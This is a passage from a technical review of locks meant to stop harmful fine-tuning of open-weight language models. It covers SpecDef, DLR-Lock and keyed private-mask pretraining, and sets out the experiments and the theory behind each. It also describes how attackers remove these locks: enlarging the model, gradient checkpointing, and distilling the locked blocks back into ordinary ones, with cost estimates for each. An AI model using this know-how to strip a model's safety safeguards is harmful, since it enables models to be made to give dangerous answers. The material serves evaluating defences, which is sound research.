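| Harmful fine-tuning, 10⁻⁶ | 293, target reached | 33, some broke | 13, some broke | 10, all broke |
| Harmful fine-tuning, 10⁻⁵ | 63, target reached | 13, some broke | 10, some broke | 10, all broke |

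In the relearning test, every run broke at all five learning rates once *α* reached 2,500. Harmful fine-tuning was harder to stop. Some runs survived at four of the five rates when *α* was 10,000, and all runs broke at the next value tested, one million.

A count of ten means that the model had already broken at the first check. In these tests, training usually broke the locked model and rarely produced the slow progress that the theory of step counts describes. The one likely case of slow progress is relearning at 10⁻⁶ with *α* = 1,000. Its average of 176 steps and standard deviation of 288 fit two runs that ended at the first check and one that ran all 510 steps without reaching the target. Everywhere else in the two tests, locked runs lasted fewer than 50 steps on average.

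At lower learning rates, training should be slow but stable. The group did not report tests of the locked Llama models below 10⁻⁶, the lowest rate at which the unlocked model reached the target. Their results do extend slightly below the nominal rates, because the learning rate rose gradually over the first tenth of each run. After ten of 510 steps it had reached about a fifth of its nominal value, so a model that broke by then at a nominal 10⁻⁶ had trained at no more than about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

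The lock left the model's abilities nearly unchanged before any further training. Rosati and colleagues compared scores before and after locking with *α* set to 1,000, 100,000 and one billion. On four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning (MMLU, Winogrande, ARC and HellaSwag), no score changed by more than one point. WMDP scores changed by at most 0.1 and perplexity by at most 0.02, and none of these differences grew steadily with *α*.

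### When a weak lock speeds up training

The harmful fine-tuning results should concern developers because the lock sped up at least one attack. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the unlocked model took 293 steps to reach the target. With *α* = 10,000, the three runs lasted 13 steps on average, and not all of them broke. A run that ended that early without breaking must have reached the target, so at least one attack on the locked model succeeded within 20 steps, about fifteen times faster than without the lock. The classifier sometimes mistakes garbled text for harmful text, but the model's perplexity had not doubled in that run, so it could still write normally.

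OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave a similar result. The group used LoRA with learning rates of 10⁻⁴, 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Harmful fine-tuning of the unlocked model took 580, 236 and 193 steps respectively. With five matrices locked at *α* = 1,000, the runs lasted 16 steps or fewer on average, and some at the two lower rates ended with a working, harmful model. At *α* = 10,000, every run broke by the first check. Locking a single matrix did not stop LoRA.

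The speed-up was largest when the group added SpecDef to a model that already had an earlier defence, Representation Noising. At 10⁻⁶, with the earlier defence alone, only about 10 percent of answers were harmful after 2,597 steps. With SpecDef added at *α* = 1,000, all three runs passed 60 percent harmful answers after about 40 steps, and none of them broke.

Rosati and colleagues expected small multipliers to have this effect. The three-weight model, whose output is *abx*₁ + *cx*₂, shows how it arises with Adam. Adam largely cancels out the size of the gradient, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step. Moving *b* by 10⁻⁶ changes the product *ab* by 10⁻⁶ when *a* = 1, but by 10⁻³ when *a* = 1,000. The model therefore learns much faster along the stretched directions, as long as training stays stable.

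This complicates the choice of *α*, which starts from the smallest learning rate that has an effect. The lock can make lower rates effective, so the developer would have to look for that rate on the locked model rather than on the original.

The *α* needed also depends on which matrices are chosen. When the group repeated the harmful fine-tuning test with a new random selection, *α* = 5,000 broke all three runs at 10⁻⁶, although 10,000 had not in the main test.

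### Lower learning rates on an image model

The tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, a model that generates images from text, covered learning rates down to 10⁻⁷. The group started with a version that had been trained with a method called ESD to forget Van Gogh's style. They locked all 48 matrices through which the text influences the image, then used LoRA to retrain the model on the style with 20 images over 50 epochs (passes through the data).

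They measured protection as a gap in similarity to Van Gogh images. If images from the unlocked model after training have a similarity of 0.5 and images from the locked model have 0.3, the gap is 40 percent. A gap of zero or less means that the lock gave no protection. These are the gaps for a measure that compares visual features, in percent:

| Learning rate | *α* = 10,000 | *α* = 100,000 | *α* = 1 million | *α* = 1 billion |
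|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 69 | 77 | 77 | 77 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 44 | 44 | 77 | 77 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 33 | 40 | 77 | 77 |
| 10⁻⁶ | −8 | 34 | 50 | 77 |
| 10⁻⁷ | −9 | −2 | 39 | 77 |

Where the gap is 77 percent, the model produced only black images. In the table, protection begins where *α* times the learning rate reaches 0.1. Two further results at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ fit this pattern, with *α* = 1,000 giving a gap of 30 percent and *α* = 100 giving none. A trainer can thus cancel a tenfold increase in *α* by lowering the learning rate tenfold, as expected if curvature grows in proportion to *α* and the largest stable step shrinks accordingly. The 0.1 threshold applies only to this model and these matrices. In the relearning test, Llama broke at a product of 0.0025.

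Below the threshold, the lock did not noticeably slow training. With *α* = 10,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷, the locked model recovered the style about as well in 50 epochs as the unlocked one, which appears to have trained at the standard rate of 10⁻⁴. A model with an earlier protection, IMMA, kept a gap of more than 50 percent at the two lower rates, probably because they are normally too low to restore the style. If so, the lock made these rates high enough to work, as in the three-weight model. Perhaps training the stretched directions, 25 in each of the 48 matrices, was enough to restore the style.

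In a companion test, the group tried to restore a model's ability to generate nudity after ESD had removed it. A detector found 346 instances of nudity in the original model's images and 59 in the edited model's. Without the lock, LoRA training raised the count to 311. With all 48 matrices locked at *α* = 10,000, the count after the same training was zero. That is lower than the edited model's 59 before the training, which suggests that the images had broken down altogether. With one matrix locked, the count was 313, so the lock did nothing. With five, it was 271. Some weaker settings gave counts above 400, though these varied widely between runs. The test used only the standard learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

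### Optimisers that adjust for curvature

If the lock works through curvature, a trainer might try an optimiser that measures curvature and corrects for it. The classic example is Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. It reaches the bottom of the bowl ½(100*x*² + *y*²) in a single step, and would still do so if the 100 were a million.

The Hessian of a large model is too big to invert, so practical methods use shortcuts. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate only its diagonal, which holds the curvature for each weight separately. Muon, which does not estimate curvature, sets the non-zero singular values of each layer's matrix of proposed changes to 1, so that no single direction dominates the step.

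Rosati and colleagues repeated the relearning test with each of them at three learning rates. Sophia did worst, with every run breaking within 20 steps at *α* = 1,000. Some AdaHessian runs survived at the lowest rate, 10⁻⁶, but all of them broke at *α* = 10,000. Muon lasted longest, and a weak lock helped it. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, it needed 316 steps on the unlocked model and 140 with *α* = 1,000. None of its runs broke at *α* = 1,000, but all of them broke at *α* = 100,000. The lowest rate tried with Muon was 10⁻⁵, so this test does not show how it would do at lower rates.

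The group searched training settings more thoroughly in a toy experiment, in which a three-layer network with eight units in each hidden layer learned to tell apart points on two intertwined spirals. They tested six optimisers before and after locking, trying learning rates down to 10⁻⁹ and varying other settings. Adam's best learning rate fell from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷, and its accuracy after 1,000 epochs fell from 81 to 65 percent, where guessing would give 50. Accuracy fell from 80 to 65 percent with AdaHessian, and from 84 to 62 percent with KFAC, which approximates larger blocks of the Hessian. Newton's method reached only 62 percent both before and after locking.

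This is better evidence of slow training than the Llama results, because the group searched for the best settings again after locking the network. The group also computed the small network's full Hessian and found that most of the added curvature lay off the diagonal, in the blocks that link different layers. Methods that use only the diagonal miss this curvature, which may be why the shortcuts fail.

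The theory is less conclusive for Newton's method itself, because its speed depends on how quickly the Hessian changes from place to place, not just on how large it is. In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Rosati and colleagues describe SpecDef as provably slowing second-order methods, the class that includes Newton's method. The proof in their appendix is more limited. It shows that stretching the weights allows the Hessian to change faster, but guarantees that change only under extra conditions.

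### Why a larger model can undo the lock

None of these trainers tried to remove the stretch. The theoretical part of the paper covers someone who does, starting with where a developer could get unlimited curvature.

Suppose that every input has a length of at most *c*, and that the activation functions have slopes and second derivatives no larger than about 1. The curvature of the network's output then comes from products of inputs, activation slopes and weight matrices, so

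largest singular value of the Hessian ≤ *c* × *K*

where *K* depends only on the weights. If *c* is 10 and *K* is 50, no choice of data or activation function can push the curvature above 500. A developer who wants to raise it to any desired level while keeping the outputs the same must therefore change the weight matrices.

The other theorem concerns the way back. Let *M* be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the locked model. For every whole number *k*, there is a model about *k* times larger that gives the same outputs and in which

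largest singular value of any weight matrix ≤ *M*^(1/*k*)

Anyone who has the weights can construct this model without knowing a secret.

The *k*th root puts the developer at a disadvantage. Suppose that training works normally as long as no singular value exceeds *r*. The attacker then needs *M*^(1/*k*) ≤ *r*, so *k* must be at least log *M* / log *r*. If *r* is 32 and *M* is one million, *k* = 4 is enough, because 32^4 is slightly more than a million. If the developer raises *M* a millionfold, to a trillion, *k* = 8 is enough, so the attacker's model only doubles in size. Since *M* is proportional to *α*, the work needed to undo the lock grows linearly with *k* but only logarithmically with *α*.

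Rosati and colleagues concede that the basic SpecDef construction is not secure against someone who recognises it. The theorem therefore matters most for disguised versions, because it applies no matter how well the developer hides the stretch.

### The measured cost

The group first checked the theorem on the ELM-treated Llama model with a single locked matrix and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Without the lock, relearning took 80 steps. With *α* at 100,000, the smallest *k* that made the model trainable again was 2, and relearning took 130 steps. With *α* at one million, *k* had to be at least 3, and relearning took 100 steps. With *α* at one billion, *k* had to be at least 4, and relearning took 30 steps. Multiplying *α* by 10,000 only doubled the *k* required.

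These results agree with the formula. If *M* is roughly equal to *α*, the reduced values at which training worked were about 316, 100 and 178. In two cases with *k* one step lower, the value was 1,000 and the model still broke. The largest singular value that this model could tolerate in one matrix must therefore lie between 316 and 1,000.

They then locked every layer of a much smaller model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct. Before locking, ten steps of training were enough to remove its safeguards and make more than 70 percent of its answers harmful. Locking increased it from 360 million to 876 million parameters, which is a burden on ordinary users as well. To make the locked model trainable again at the smallest effective learning rate, 10⁻⁷, an attacker had to enlarge it further:

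| *α* | Size needed, compared with the locked model |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | about 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | about 6 times |
| 10,000,000 | about 10 times |

The model's size rises faster than the simple formula predicts. If the tolerated value *r* were constant, going from 100,000 to 10 million would raise the size from 4 times the original to only 5.6 times. Rosati and colleagues explain that moderate singular values in many layers multiply together and produce very large signals and gradients, so a network with more layers can tolerate only smaller singular values in each layer. If *k* is the size ratio, *r* fell from about 18 to 10 and then to 5 as the model grew.

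Even so, the extra memory and time were small in absolute terms. For an enlarged model of 4.99 billion parameters, the sixfold case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If ten steps are enough to remove the safeguards, fine-tuning takes 75 seconds.

These figures also give a rough idea of the locking factor. The enlarged model has about 14 times as many parameters as the original 360 million, and the time per step grew more slowly than the size. If the number of steps returns to normal, the factor for an informed attacker is probably no more than about 14 in this case. It could be much lower if the attacker finds a method that needs less compute. For Llama with five locked matrices, the proportional increase in compute would be even smaller, because most of the model would not need to grow.

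### Accidental users and determined attackers

In the safety setting, where nobody is trying to defeat the lock, the results are fairly encouraging. Someone who follows a standard recipe would probably see a strongly locked model stop working within the first few dozen steps, so they could not weaken its refusals without noticing. Standard recipes also tend to use learning rates well above the lowest ones tested, and the lock is most reliable at those higher rates. However, the language-model tests all used harmful data. Because the stretch does not depend on the data, it is reasonable to infer that the lock would equally stop someone training on harmless customer records, but the group did not test this.

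The developer would also have to choose a high enough *α*. A lock with *α* set to 1,000 might break the model for one user but let another remove its safeguards in a tenth of the usual time. For a developer who wants to show reasonable care, such a lock would be worse than releasing the model without one.

The lock adds little in the security setting. A developer who expects skilled attackers has to assume that they can train the model, but can try to estimate beforehand what they would gain. Wallace (2026), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describes training OpenAI's gpt-oss for dangerous abilities, including on capture-the-flag hacking challenges, and comparing it with other models. The trained version still performed below OpenAI's o3, and Wallace concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little new harm. Such an estimate doesn't depend on a lock working,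 although it can go out of date as training methods improve.

### Does the limit apply to every method?

Rosati and colleagues conclude from the two theorems that any open-weight safety method that maximises the time to converge on unsafe objectives is open to this attack. The assumptions support only the narrower claim in the abstract, that this is true of "a broad class" of methods.

The first theorem covers changes that keep the model's outputs nearly the same and can raise its curvature without limit. It does not cover defences that change what the model computes, or defences that slow training by making the gradients small, which requires no increase in curvature. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their framework does not rule out earlier defences that seem to rely on flat regions of the loss. Those defences turned out to be weak for other reasons, but the theorem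 does not prove that every defence of that kind must be weak.

The theorems also don't rule out slowing training by moving the weights far from a solution or trapping them in a bad local minimum. The group has good reasons for rejecting both options, but those reasons don't prove that both would fail.

Lower curvature also doesn't guarantee fast training. The second theorem guarantees smaller singular values, and the group shows that these lower an upper bound on the curvature of the network's output. Lower curvature permits larger steps, but a model on a plateau can still learn slowly. The group showed by experiment, not proof, that training recovers, using Llama with one locked matrix and SmolLM2 with all layers locked.

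The assumptions about the architecture are less of a problem. Inputs to real models are bounded, and common activation functions meet the conditions at least approximately. Attention is more complicated, but its contribution to the curvature is limited once the weights are fixed. The limit therefore appears to hold for locks that stretch the weights of an ordinary network and preserve its outputs.

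However, both theorems are about the number of training steps. They don't establish how easily an attacker could undo a lock that increases the computing resources needed for each step, as DLR-Lock does.

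## Making every training step more expensive

Rosati and colleagues conclude that future locks will have to do more than control how fast training converges. Sakamoto and colleagues designed DLR-Lock to make each training step require more computing resources instead. They sort earlier locks into symmetry-based, barrier-based and penalty-based kinds, and they sought an alternative to manipulating curvature because they saw a basic difficulty in all three.

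### Symmetries, barriers and penalties

A symmetry-based lock rewrites the weights without changing the outputs. For example, the ReLU activation keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Dividing the weights before it by 100 and multiplying the weights after it by 100 therefore leaves the output unchanged, but it changes the curvature. For a product of two matrices, scaling one up by *a* and the other down by *a* makes the condition number grow at least as fast as *a*⁴, which is 100 million when *a* = 100. In the Apple group's test on 64-by-64 matrices, plain gradient descent was stable only at the smallest of three learning rates and stalled at a far higher loss than it reached without the scaling. Adam converged at all three rates, though more slowly. The weakness is again that an informed attacker can easily reverse the rewriting. The 2026 version of SpecDef belongs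 to this class because it pairs each stretch with an exact correction.

A barrier-based lock adds a module that makes gradients explode or vanish as training works backwards through the model. An attacker could remove a separate module, so the developer has to train the barrier into parts the model needs. But a module trained to imitate another tends to be smooth, with gradients that don't explode or vanish. Strengthening a built-in barrier therefore makes it harder to preserve the model's quality.

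In a penalty-based lock, the developer trains the model to maximise some measure of how hard it is to train further, while holding its outputs steady. Sakamoto and colleagues place the 2025 version of SpecDef in this category. They call the approach self-defeating because the developer has to use gradient descent to find weights on which gradient descent works badly.

They tested this on a two-layer network that classifies MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Starting from the trained network, they used gradient descent to preserve the outputs while increasing a stand-in for difficulty, either the distance from the starting weights or the sum of the curvatures in all directions. They tried 29 ways of balancing the two aims, each at three learning rates. No run reached a high level of difficulty with the outputs intact. Yet such weights exist, because rescaling the two layers as described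 above raises both measures without changing the outputs. Restricting the curvature measure to the first layer, or to a random tenth or half of the weights, did not help.

This is modest evidence for a broad claim, because the network was tiny, the group used one optimiser, and neither stand-in measures how hard the network is to fine-tune. The experiment shows that gradient descent is a poor way to find such weights, but a developer who can construct them directly doesn't need to search for them. The known constructions are symmetries, which an informed attacker can reverse, though nobody has shown that every construction must have this weakness.

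### What training has to store

DLR-Lock relies on the fact that training a network takes more memory than running it. Suppose one layer computes *y* = *wx*. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is *x* times the slope with respect to *y*, so updating *w* requires *x*. The training program computes these slopes backwards from the last layer, after running the whole network forwards, so it must keep each layer's input in memory until it returns to that layer. A program that only runs the model can discard *x* as soon as it has *y*.

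*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that the memory needed for this standard form of training grows linearly with the number of operations in the network. Training a chain of 141 layers therefore takes about 141 times as much memory for intermediate values as training one such layer, while running the chain takes hardly any more of this memory than running one layer.

A deep network takes about as much arithmetic to train as a shallow one with the same number of weights. By the usual count, running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training takes about six, however the developer arranges the weights into layers. DLR-Lock instead relies mainly on memory use and on the inefficiency of hardware at long chains of small operations.

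### The replacement network

Language models usually alternate attention layers with feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. In Qwen3, the open-weight family used in the experiments, a feed-forward block has three large matrices. Two of them each expand the token's vector from width *d* to a larger inner width. The block passes one of the results through an activation function and multiplies it by the other, and the third matrix brings the product back to width *d*.

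DLR-Lock replaces each feed-forward block with a deep low-rank residual network, or DLR-Net. Starting from the vector *h*₀ that enters the block, layer *i* computes

*h*ᵢ₊₁ = *h*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ *U*ᵢ act(*V*ᵢ norm(*h*ᵢ))

where norm rescales the vector to a standard size, *V*ᵢ compresses it from width *d* to a much smaller width *r* (the rank), act is the activation function, and *U*ᵢ expands the result to width *d* again. The number *a*ᵢ starts at zero and changes during training, so at first every layer simply passes its input on. Each layer makes a small correction to the vector, and the whole chain has to reproduce what the original block did.

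The developer chooses the rank, and the number of weights in the original block then fixes the depth:

depth = (weights in the original block) / (2*dr* + weights for normalisation), rounded down.

In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the family, *d* is 1,024 and the inner width is 3,072, so the original block has 3 × 1,024 × 3,072 = 9,437,184 weights. With a rank of 32, the two matrices in each new layer have 2 × 1,024 × 32 = 65,536 weights, and normalisation and *a*ᵢ add 1,025, for a total of 66,561. The original block has 141.8 times as many, so the DLR-Net has 141 layers. The model's 28 feed-forward blocks become 3,948 small layers in sequence.

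Sakamoto and colleagues count 3*d* + 2*r* stored values per token for each new layer, which is 3,136 here. The original block stores its input before and after normalisation, plus four vectors of the inner width. By the same count, that is 2 × 1,024 + 4 × 3,072 = 14,336 values per token. The table compares the two at two bytes per value for the 8,192-token batch used in the main experiments.

| | Original block | DLR-Net |
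|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9.4 million | 9.4 million |
| Stored values per token | 14,336 | 442,176 |
| Memory for all 28 blocks | 6.6 GB | 203 GB |

The DLR-Nets need 31 times as much memory for intermediate values, far more than the 80 GB of the H100 processors that the group used. Freezing their weights and training only the rest of the model saves some of this memory, but the program still needs the input to each normalisation step to pass gradients back to earlier parts of the model. Every layer therefore stores *d* + *r* values, for a total of 148,896 per token and block, ten times the original figure.

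### From memory to cost

The group uses this count to bound the compute needed for fine-tuning. If each token takes 31 times as much memory, about 1/31 as many tokens fit on a processor at once. If that also makes the processor handle tokens 31 times more slowly, the job takes 31 times as many GPU-hours. With the number of weights held equal, the depth is proportional to the inner width divided by *r*, and the stored values are proportional to *d* times the depth. The ratio of new to old storage therefore grows as *d*/*r*, which is 32 for Qwen3-0.6B. The group's proposition is that the locking factor is at least a constant times *d*/*r*.

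The proposition assumes that the attacker keeps every intermediate value in memory, that the feed-forward blocks account for most of the memory in use, that a processor's speed is proportional to the largest batch that fits in memory, and that the locked model needs as many training tokens as the original. The last assumption is cautious, since the locked model may need more.

That assumption about speed is doubtful, because a larger batch speeds up a processor only until its arithmetic units are busy. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) found that language models train stably even on one sequence at a time, and learn at least as much from a given amount of computation as with large batches. They recommend the smallest batch that keeps the processor at full speed. They tested unlocked models of up to four billion parameters, but the result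 suggests that having to use small batches need not hinder an attacker much.

The assumption that the attacker stores everything is even more restrictive. The formal locking factor is based on the strategy that needs the fewest resources, but the proposition covers only the strategy of storing everything. It describes how fast that strategy's memory requirement grows and guarantees nothing about the resources other training methods would need.

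### Copying the original blocks

The developer makes the lock by distillation in two phases. In the first, each DLR-Net is trained separately to reproduce the output of the block it will replace, using vectors recorded from the original model as it processes web text. For Qwen3-0.6B, this took 500,000 steps per block, with 4,096 tokens in each step. Each DLR-Net was a good copy on its own, but the errors accumulated. With all 28 in place, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text was 182, compared with 21.5 for the original.

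In the second phase, the developer trains all the DLR-Nets together, keeping the rest of the model fixed, so that the full model's predictions match the original's for the 1,000 tokens to which the original gives the highest probability at each position. After 100,000 steps of 8,192 tokens each, perplexity had fallen to 23.4. In this phase, the developer faces the same memory problem as an attacker, but only once.

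Skipping the first phase gave worse results at every budget the group tried. They conclude that a developer has to pretrain an ordinary model and lock it afterwards, rather than build the DLR-Nets in from the start.

### What the locked model loses

SpecDef changes a model's scores by a point at most, because its correction is exact. DLR-Lock only approximates the original blocks, and the difference shows, especially in the larger model. These are percentages of correct answers:

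| Test | 0.6B original | 0.6B locked | 8B original | 8B locked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 40.3 | 36.8 | 73.0 | 58.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 55.9 | 50.7 | 80.9 | 76.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.7 | 29.0 | 56.7 | 49.7 |
| HellaSwag | 47.3 | 43.5 | 74.9 | 70.1 |
| Winogrande | 56.4 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 68.2 |
| BoolQ | 63.8 | 63.8 | 86.6 | 83.5 |
| PIQA | 67.3 | 65.3 | 77.8 | 75.7 |

On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the locked 8-billion-parameter model scores only slightly above the unlocked 1.7-billion-parameter model's 55.4, so it is hard to say that such a lock preserves the model's usefulness.

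Sakamoto and colleagues blame these losses on two features of the test. They had to lock Qwen3 on a different collection of text from the one its developer used for pretraining, and they gave the second phase the same 820 million tokens at every model size. Tripling the length of that phase for the 0.6B model brought its Wikipedia perplexity back to 21.5. They also pretrained three models of their own and locked them on the same text, and no score fell by more than 2.9 points. But these models had seen only 140 billion tokens and scored about 25 percent on MMLU, which is no better than guessing, so they had little knowledge to lose. It is not known whether a longer second phase would restore the 15 points that the 8B model lost.

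The locked model is also slower to run, because each of its small layers has to wait for the one before. The group wrote special software that keeps the vector in the processor's fast on-chip memory from one layer to the next. With it, reading a single prompt took this many times as long as with the original model:

| Tokens in the prompt | 0.6B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 1,024 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
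| 4,096 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 16,384 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 32,768 | 1.07 | 1.2 |

The slowdown shrinks as the text gets longer because attention, which the lock doesn't change, takes up a growing share of the time. These figures are for reading text. A model writes its answer one token at a time, so the slowdown for a single user waiting for a reply is probably nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

### How much more training the locked model needs

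In the main test of resistance, the group fine-tuned the locked and original versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia articles for 5,000 steps, or 41 million tokens, at four learning rates. The locked model's best loss was 2.50, and it diverged at the highest rate, where the original trained normally. The original reached 2.50 with 4.8 times fewer tokens and went on to reach 2.34. The locked model started with a perplexity of 23.4, compared with 21.5 for the original, so about 0.08 of the final 0.16 gap in loss existed before fine-tuning. But the 1.7B versions started level, and the original still reached the locked model's best loss with 10 times fewer tokens.

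The locked model also needs more computation per token, because it fits into memory at this batch size only if the program discards some intermediate values and recomputes them later. This raises the count from six to eight operations per weight per token. Multiplying 4.8 by 8/6 gives 6.4, so reaching the locked model's best result takes at least 6.4 times as much computation with the locked model as with the original.

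The difference in clock time was 109-fold. This figure overstates the lock's strength because the group measured it with unoptimised software, which is especially slow at launching thousands of small operations. With that software, a training step on the locked model took 24 times as long as on the original, and running the model without training took 12 times as long. After standard automatic compilation, which anyone can use, the training step took 5.3 times as long. Combined with the 4.8 times more tokens, that gives a factor of about 25.

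An attacker who wrote special training software might reduce the slowdown further. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that such software could never match the speed of their software for running the model, because training has to write each layer's values out to slower memory and read them back. This is a sound reason to expect some lasting slowdown, but it doesn't establish how large it would be. For this task and this way of training, the slowdown factor is between 6.4 and 25.

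It is lower for most other tasks. The table shows how many times more tokens the locked versions of the group's own models needed to reach their best or final loss than the originals needed to reach that loss. For sentiment, it compares the steps needed to reach 90 percent accuracy.

| Fine-tuning data | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Instructions (Alpaca) | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
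| Harmful answers (BeaverTails) | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Mathematics | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Program code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The lock did not reduce how much the model learned per step on sentiment, where it already has the relevant knowledge and only has to learn how to report it, but each step took longer. The formal definition requires the same slowdown factor for every task, so the easiest task sets the limit, and the lock can guarantee only the slowdown from the extra time per step.

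The harmful-answers row is the most relevant to safety, but it measures how well the model predicts unsafe text, not whether it will produce such text when asked. A model might begin to comply long before it reaches its best loss. An unlocked SmolLM2, about half the size of Qwen3-0.6B, lost its safeguards after ten steps. If a locked Qwen3-0.6B needed 30 steps, they would take under three minutes even with the slowest software, at 5.3 seconds a step.

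One control experiment casts doubt on the explanation for the extra tokens. Sakamoto and colleagues locked their 1.7B model at eight depths, from 142 layers down to one, keeping the number of weights about the same. Fine-tuning needed about as many tokens at every depth and stopped improving at about the same loss. Depth therefore makes each step slower but doesn't reduce how much the model learns from it. They attribute the reduced learning to a mismatch between the new blocks and the old, since even a single layer differs in structure from the original block. It could also be a side effect of distillation, which uses far less data than pretraining and may leave the new weights a worse starting point for learning. Distilling the original blocks into new blocks of the same design and fine-tuning the result would help distinguish these explanations.

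### Training with less memory

The memory barrier is the easiest part of the lock for attackers to get around. They can use gradient checkpointing, a standard option in training software that recomputes values instead of storing them. With checkpointing, fine-tuning the locked Qwen3-0.6B took at most 31.8 GB, less than the 37.6 GB needed for the original model without checkpointing. This removed the 203 GB requirement but added a third more arithmetic. The group cautions that one level of checkpointing may not be enough for every locked model, and further levels require more recomputation.

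LoRA, applied to the attention layers of the locked model, ran out of memory on an 80 GB processor unless it was combined with checkpointing. With checkpointing, its best loss was 2.64, well above the 2.50 from full fine-tuning.

Other research, unrelated to locks, keeps making it easier to save memory during training. Reversible networks let the training program reconstruct each layer's input from its output instead of storing it. *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025) presents a way to convert existing language models to this form with little additional training, and *RevFFN* (2025) uses reversible blocks to fine-tune all the weights of a large model on a single processor. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes training a 120-billion-parameter model this way, and reports that at five billion parameters and above, the memory savings outweighed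 the extra computation. None of these papers deals with DLR-Nets, whose long chains might cause new difficulties, but a lock that depends on scarce memory will tend to weaken as such methods improve.

### Converting the model back

An attacker can also remove the DLR-Nets by distilling them back into ordinary blocks. The attacker only has to run the locked model as an example to imitate, so none of the obstacles to training it apply. Sakamoto and colleagues consider this the most important attack, because one person can do it once and share the result.

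They measured its cost on Qwen3-0.6B. The cheapest conversion among their best results took 7.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The published step counts give the cost of making the lock:

- **First phase:** 500,000 steps × 6.5 × 10¹² operations = 3.2 × 10¹⁸
- **Second phase:** 100,000 steps × 3.0 × 10¹³ operations = 3.0 × 10¹⁸

The total is 6.2 × 10¹⁸, so removing the lock takes only about a fifth more compute than making it. Removal takes as much compute as 50 of the Wikipedia fine-tuning runs, and the group reasons that nobody who wants to fine-tune the model for a single task would bother removing the lock.

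They also compare the conversion with pretraining and find that it costs about a fifth as much, which sounds substantial. But they use a theoretical budget for pretraining, the one that gets the best model from a given amount of computation, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Developers of small models go far beyond that. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), every model in the family trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which for the smallest is 60,000 per parameter. At six operations per parameter and token, pretraining took

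6 × 0.6 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations.

The conversion takes about 1/17,000 of that compute. A single H100 sustaining 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a fifth of its nominal maximum, would finish in about ten hours, plus the time to run the locked model for comparison.

The threat model assumes that reconstructing a comparable model costs about as much as pretraining one, and it excludes attackers who can afford either. For Qwen3-0.6B, reconstruction is thousands of times cheaper than pretraining, so the exclusion, which seems to cover only large companies, also covers anyone who can rent a processor for a day.

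Converting first and fine-tuning afterwards also caps the locking factor, and the cap falls as the number of jobs grows. Let *R* be the cost of the conversion, *c* the cost of a fine-tuning job on the original model and *n* the number of such jobs. If the converted model is as easy to train as the original, the average factor per job is at most

1 + *R*/(*nc*).

With *R* = 50*c*, this is 51 for a single job, 6 for ten jobs and 2 for fifty. The factor is about 1 for people who download a copy that somebody else converted. For a very short job, the limit is high, but the attacker can fine-tune the locked model directly. Even then, the lock can add at most ten hours of processor time.

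Some of the evidence favours the developer. The converted model imitates the locked one, so it also lacks any knowledge the locked model lost in locking. Its perplexity was still falling at the largest budget tested. The group did not report fine-tuning a converted model, and if distillation itself makes weights harder to train, some of the resistance to fine-tuning may survive the conversion.

An attacker also lacks the developer's data, which is a small handicap. A conversion using 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations reached a perplexity of 15.2 with the collection used for locking, and 15.7 or 16.1 with public web text, depending on how clean the text was. Even this larger number of operations is only 1/4,500 of the number used in pretraining.

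A developer could spend more on the lock to try to make it more expensive to remove. The group measured removal for only one locked model, so nobody knows whether the two costs rise together. If they do, a lock that cost a tenth of the model's pretraining cost to remove would also add nearly a tenth to the developer's own bill.

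## Locks for which the developer keeps a key

SpecDef and DLR-Lock obstruct fine-tuning for everyone who downloads the model, whether a hospital adapting it to medical records or someone removing its safeguards. The developer can exempt the hospital by sending it the original weights, but then an outside party has a complete unlocked model. With a keyed lock, everyone downloads the same weights, and authorised parties also receive a secret that makes fine-tuning work better.

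### Training only part of the network

Wang and colleagues call their version private mask pre-training (PMP). The developer has to build it in while creating the model:

1. **Choose the weights.** Start training a randomly initialised network, for 500 steps in the experiments. At each step, select the 70 percent of weights with the largest gradients. Keep the first selection that stays almost the same for five steps, which means that at least 99 percent of the weights in either of two successive selections are in both.
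2. **Pretrain.** Train only the selected weights on the full dataset. The other 30 percent keep their random starting values, though the network still uses them in every calculation.
3. **Publish.** Release all the weights but keep secret the list of which ones were trained. This list is the mask, and it serves as the key.

An authorised user receives the mask and fine-tunes only the trained weights, while everyone else has to update every weight in the model. At one bit per weight, the mask for a model with 1.1 billion weights is about 140 megabytes. The selection rule comes from research on "lottery tickets", small subnetworks that can learn about as well as the whole network and can sometimes be identified early in training.

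### Why updating every weight might do harm

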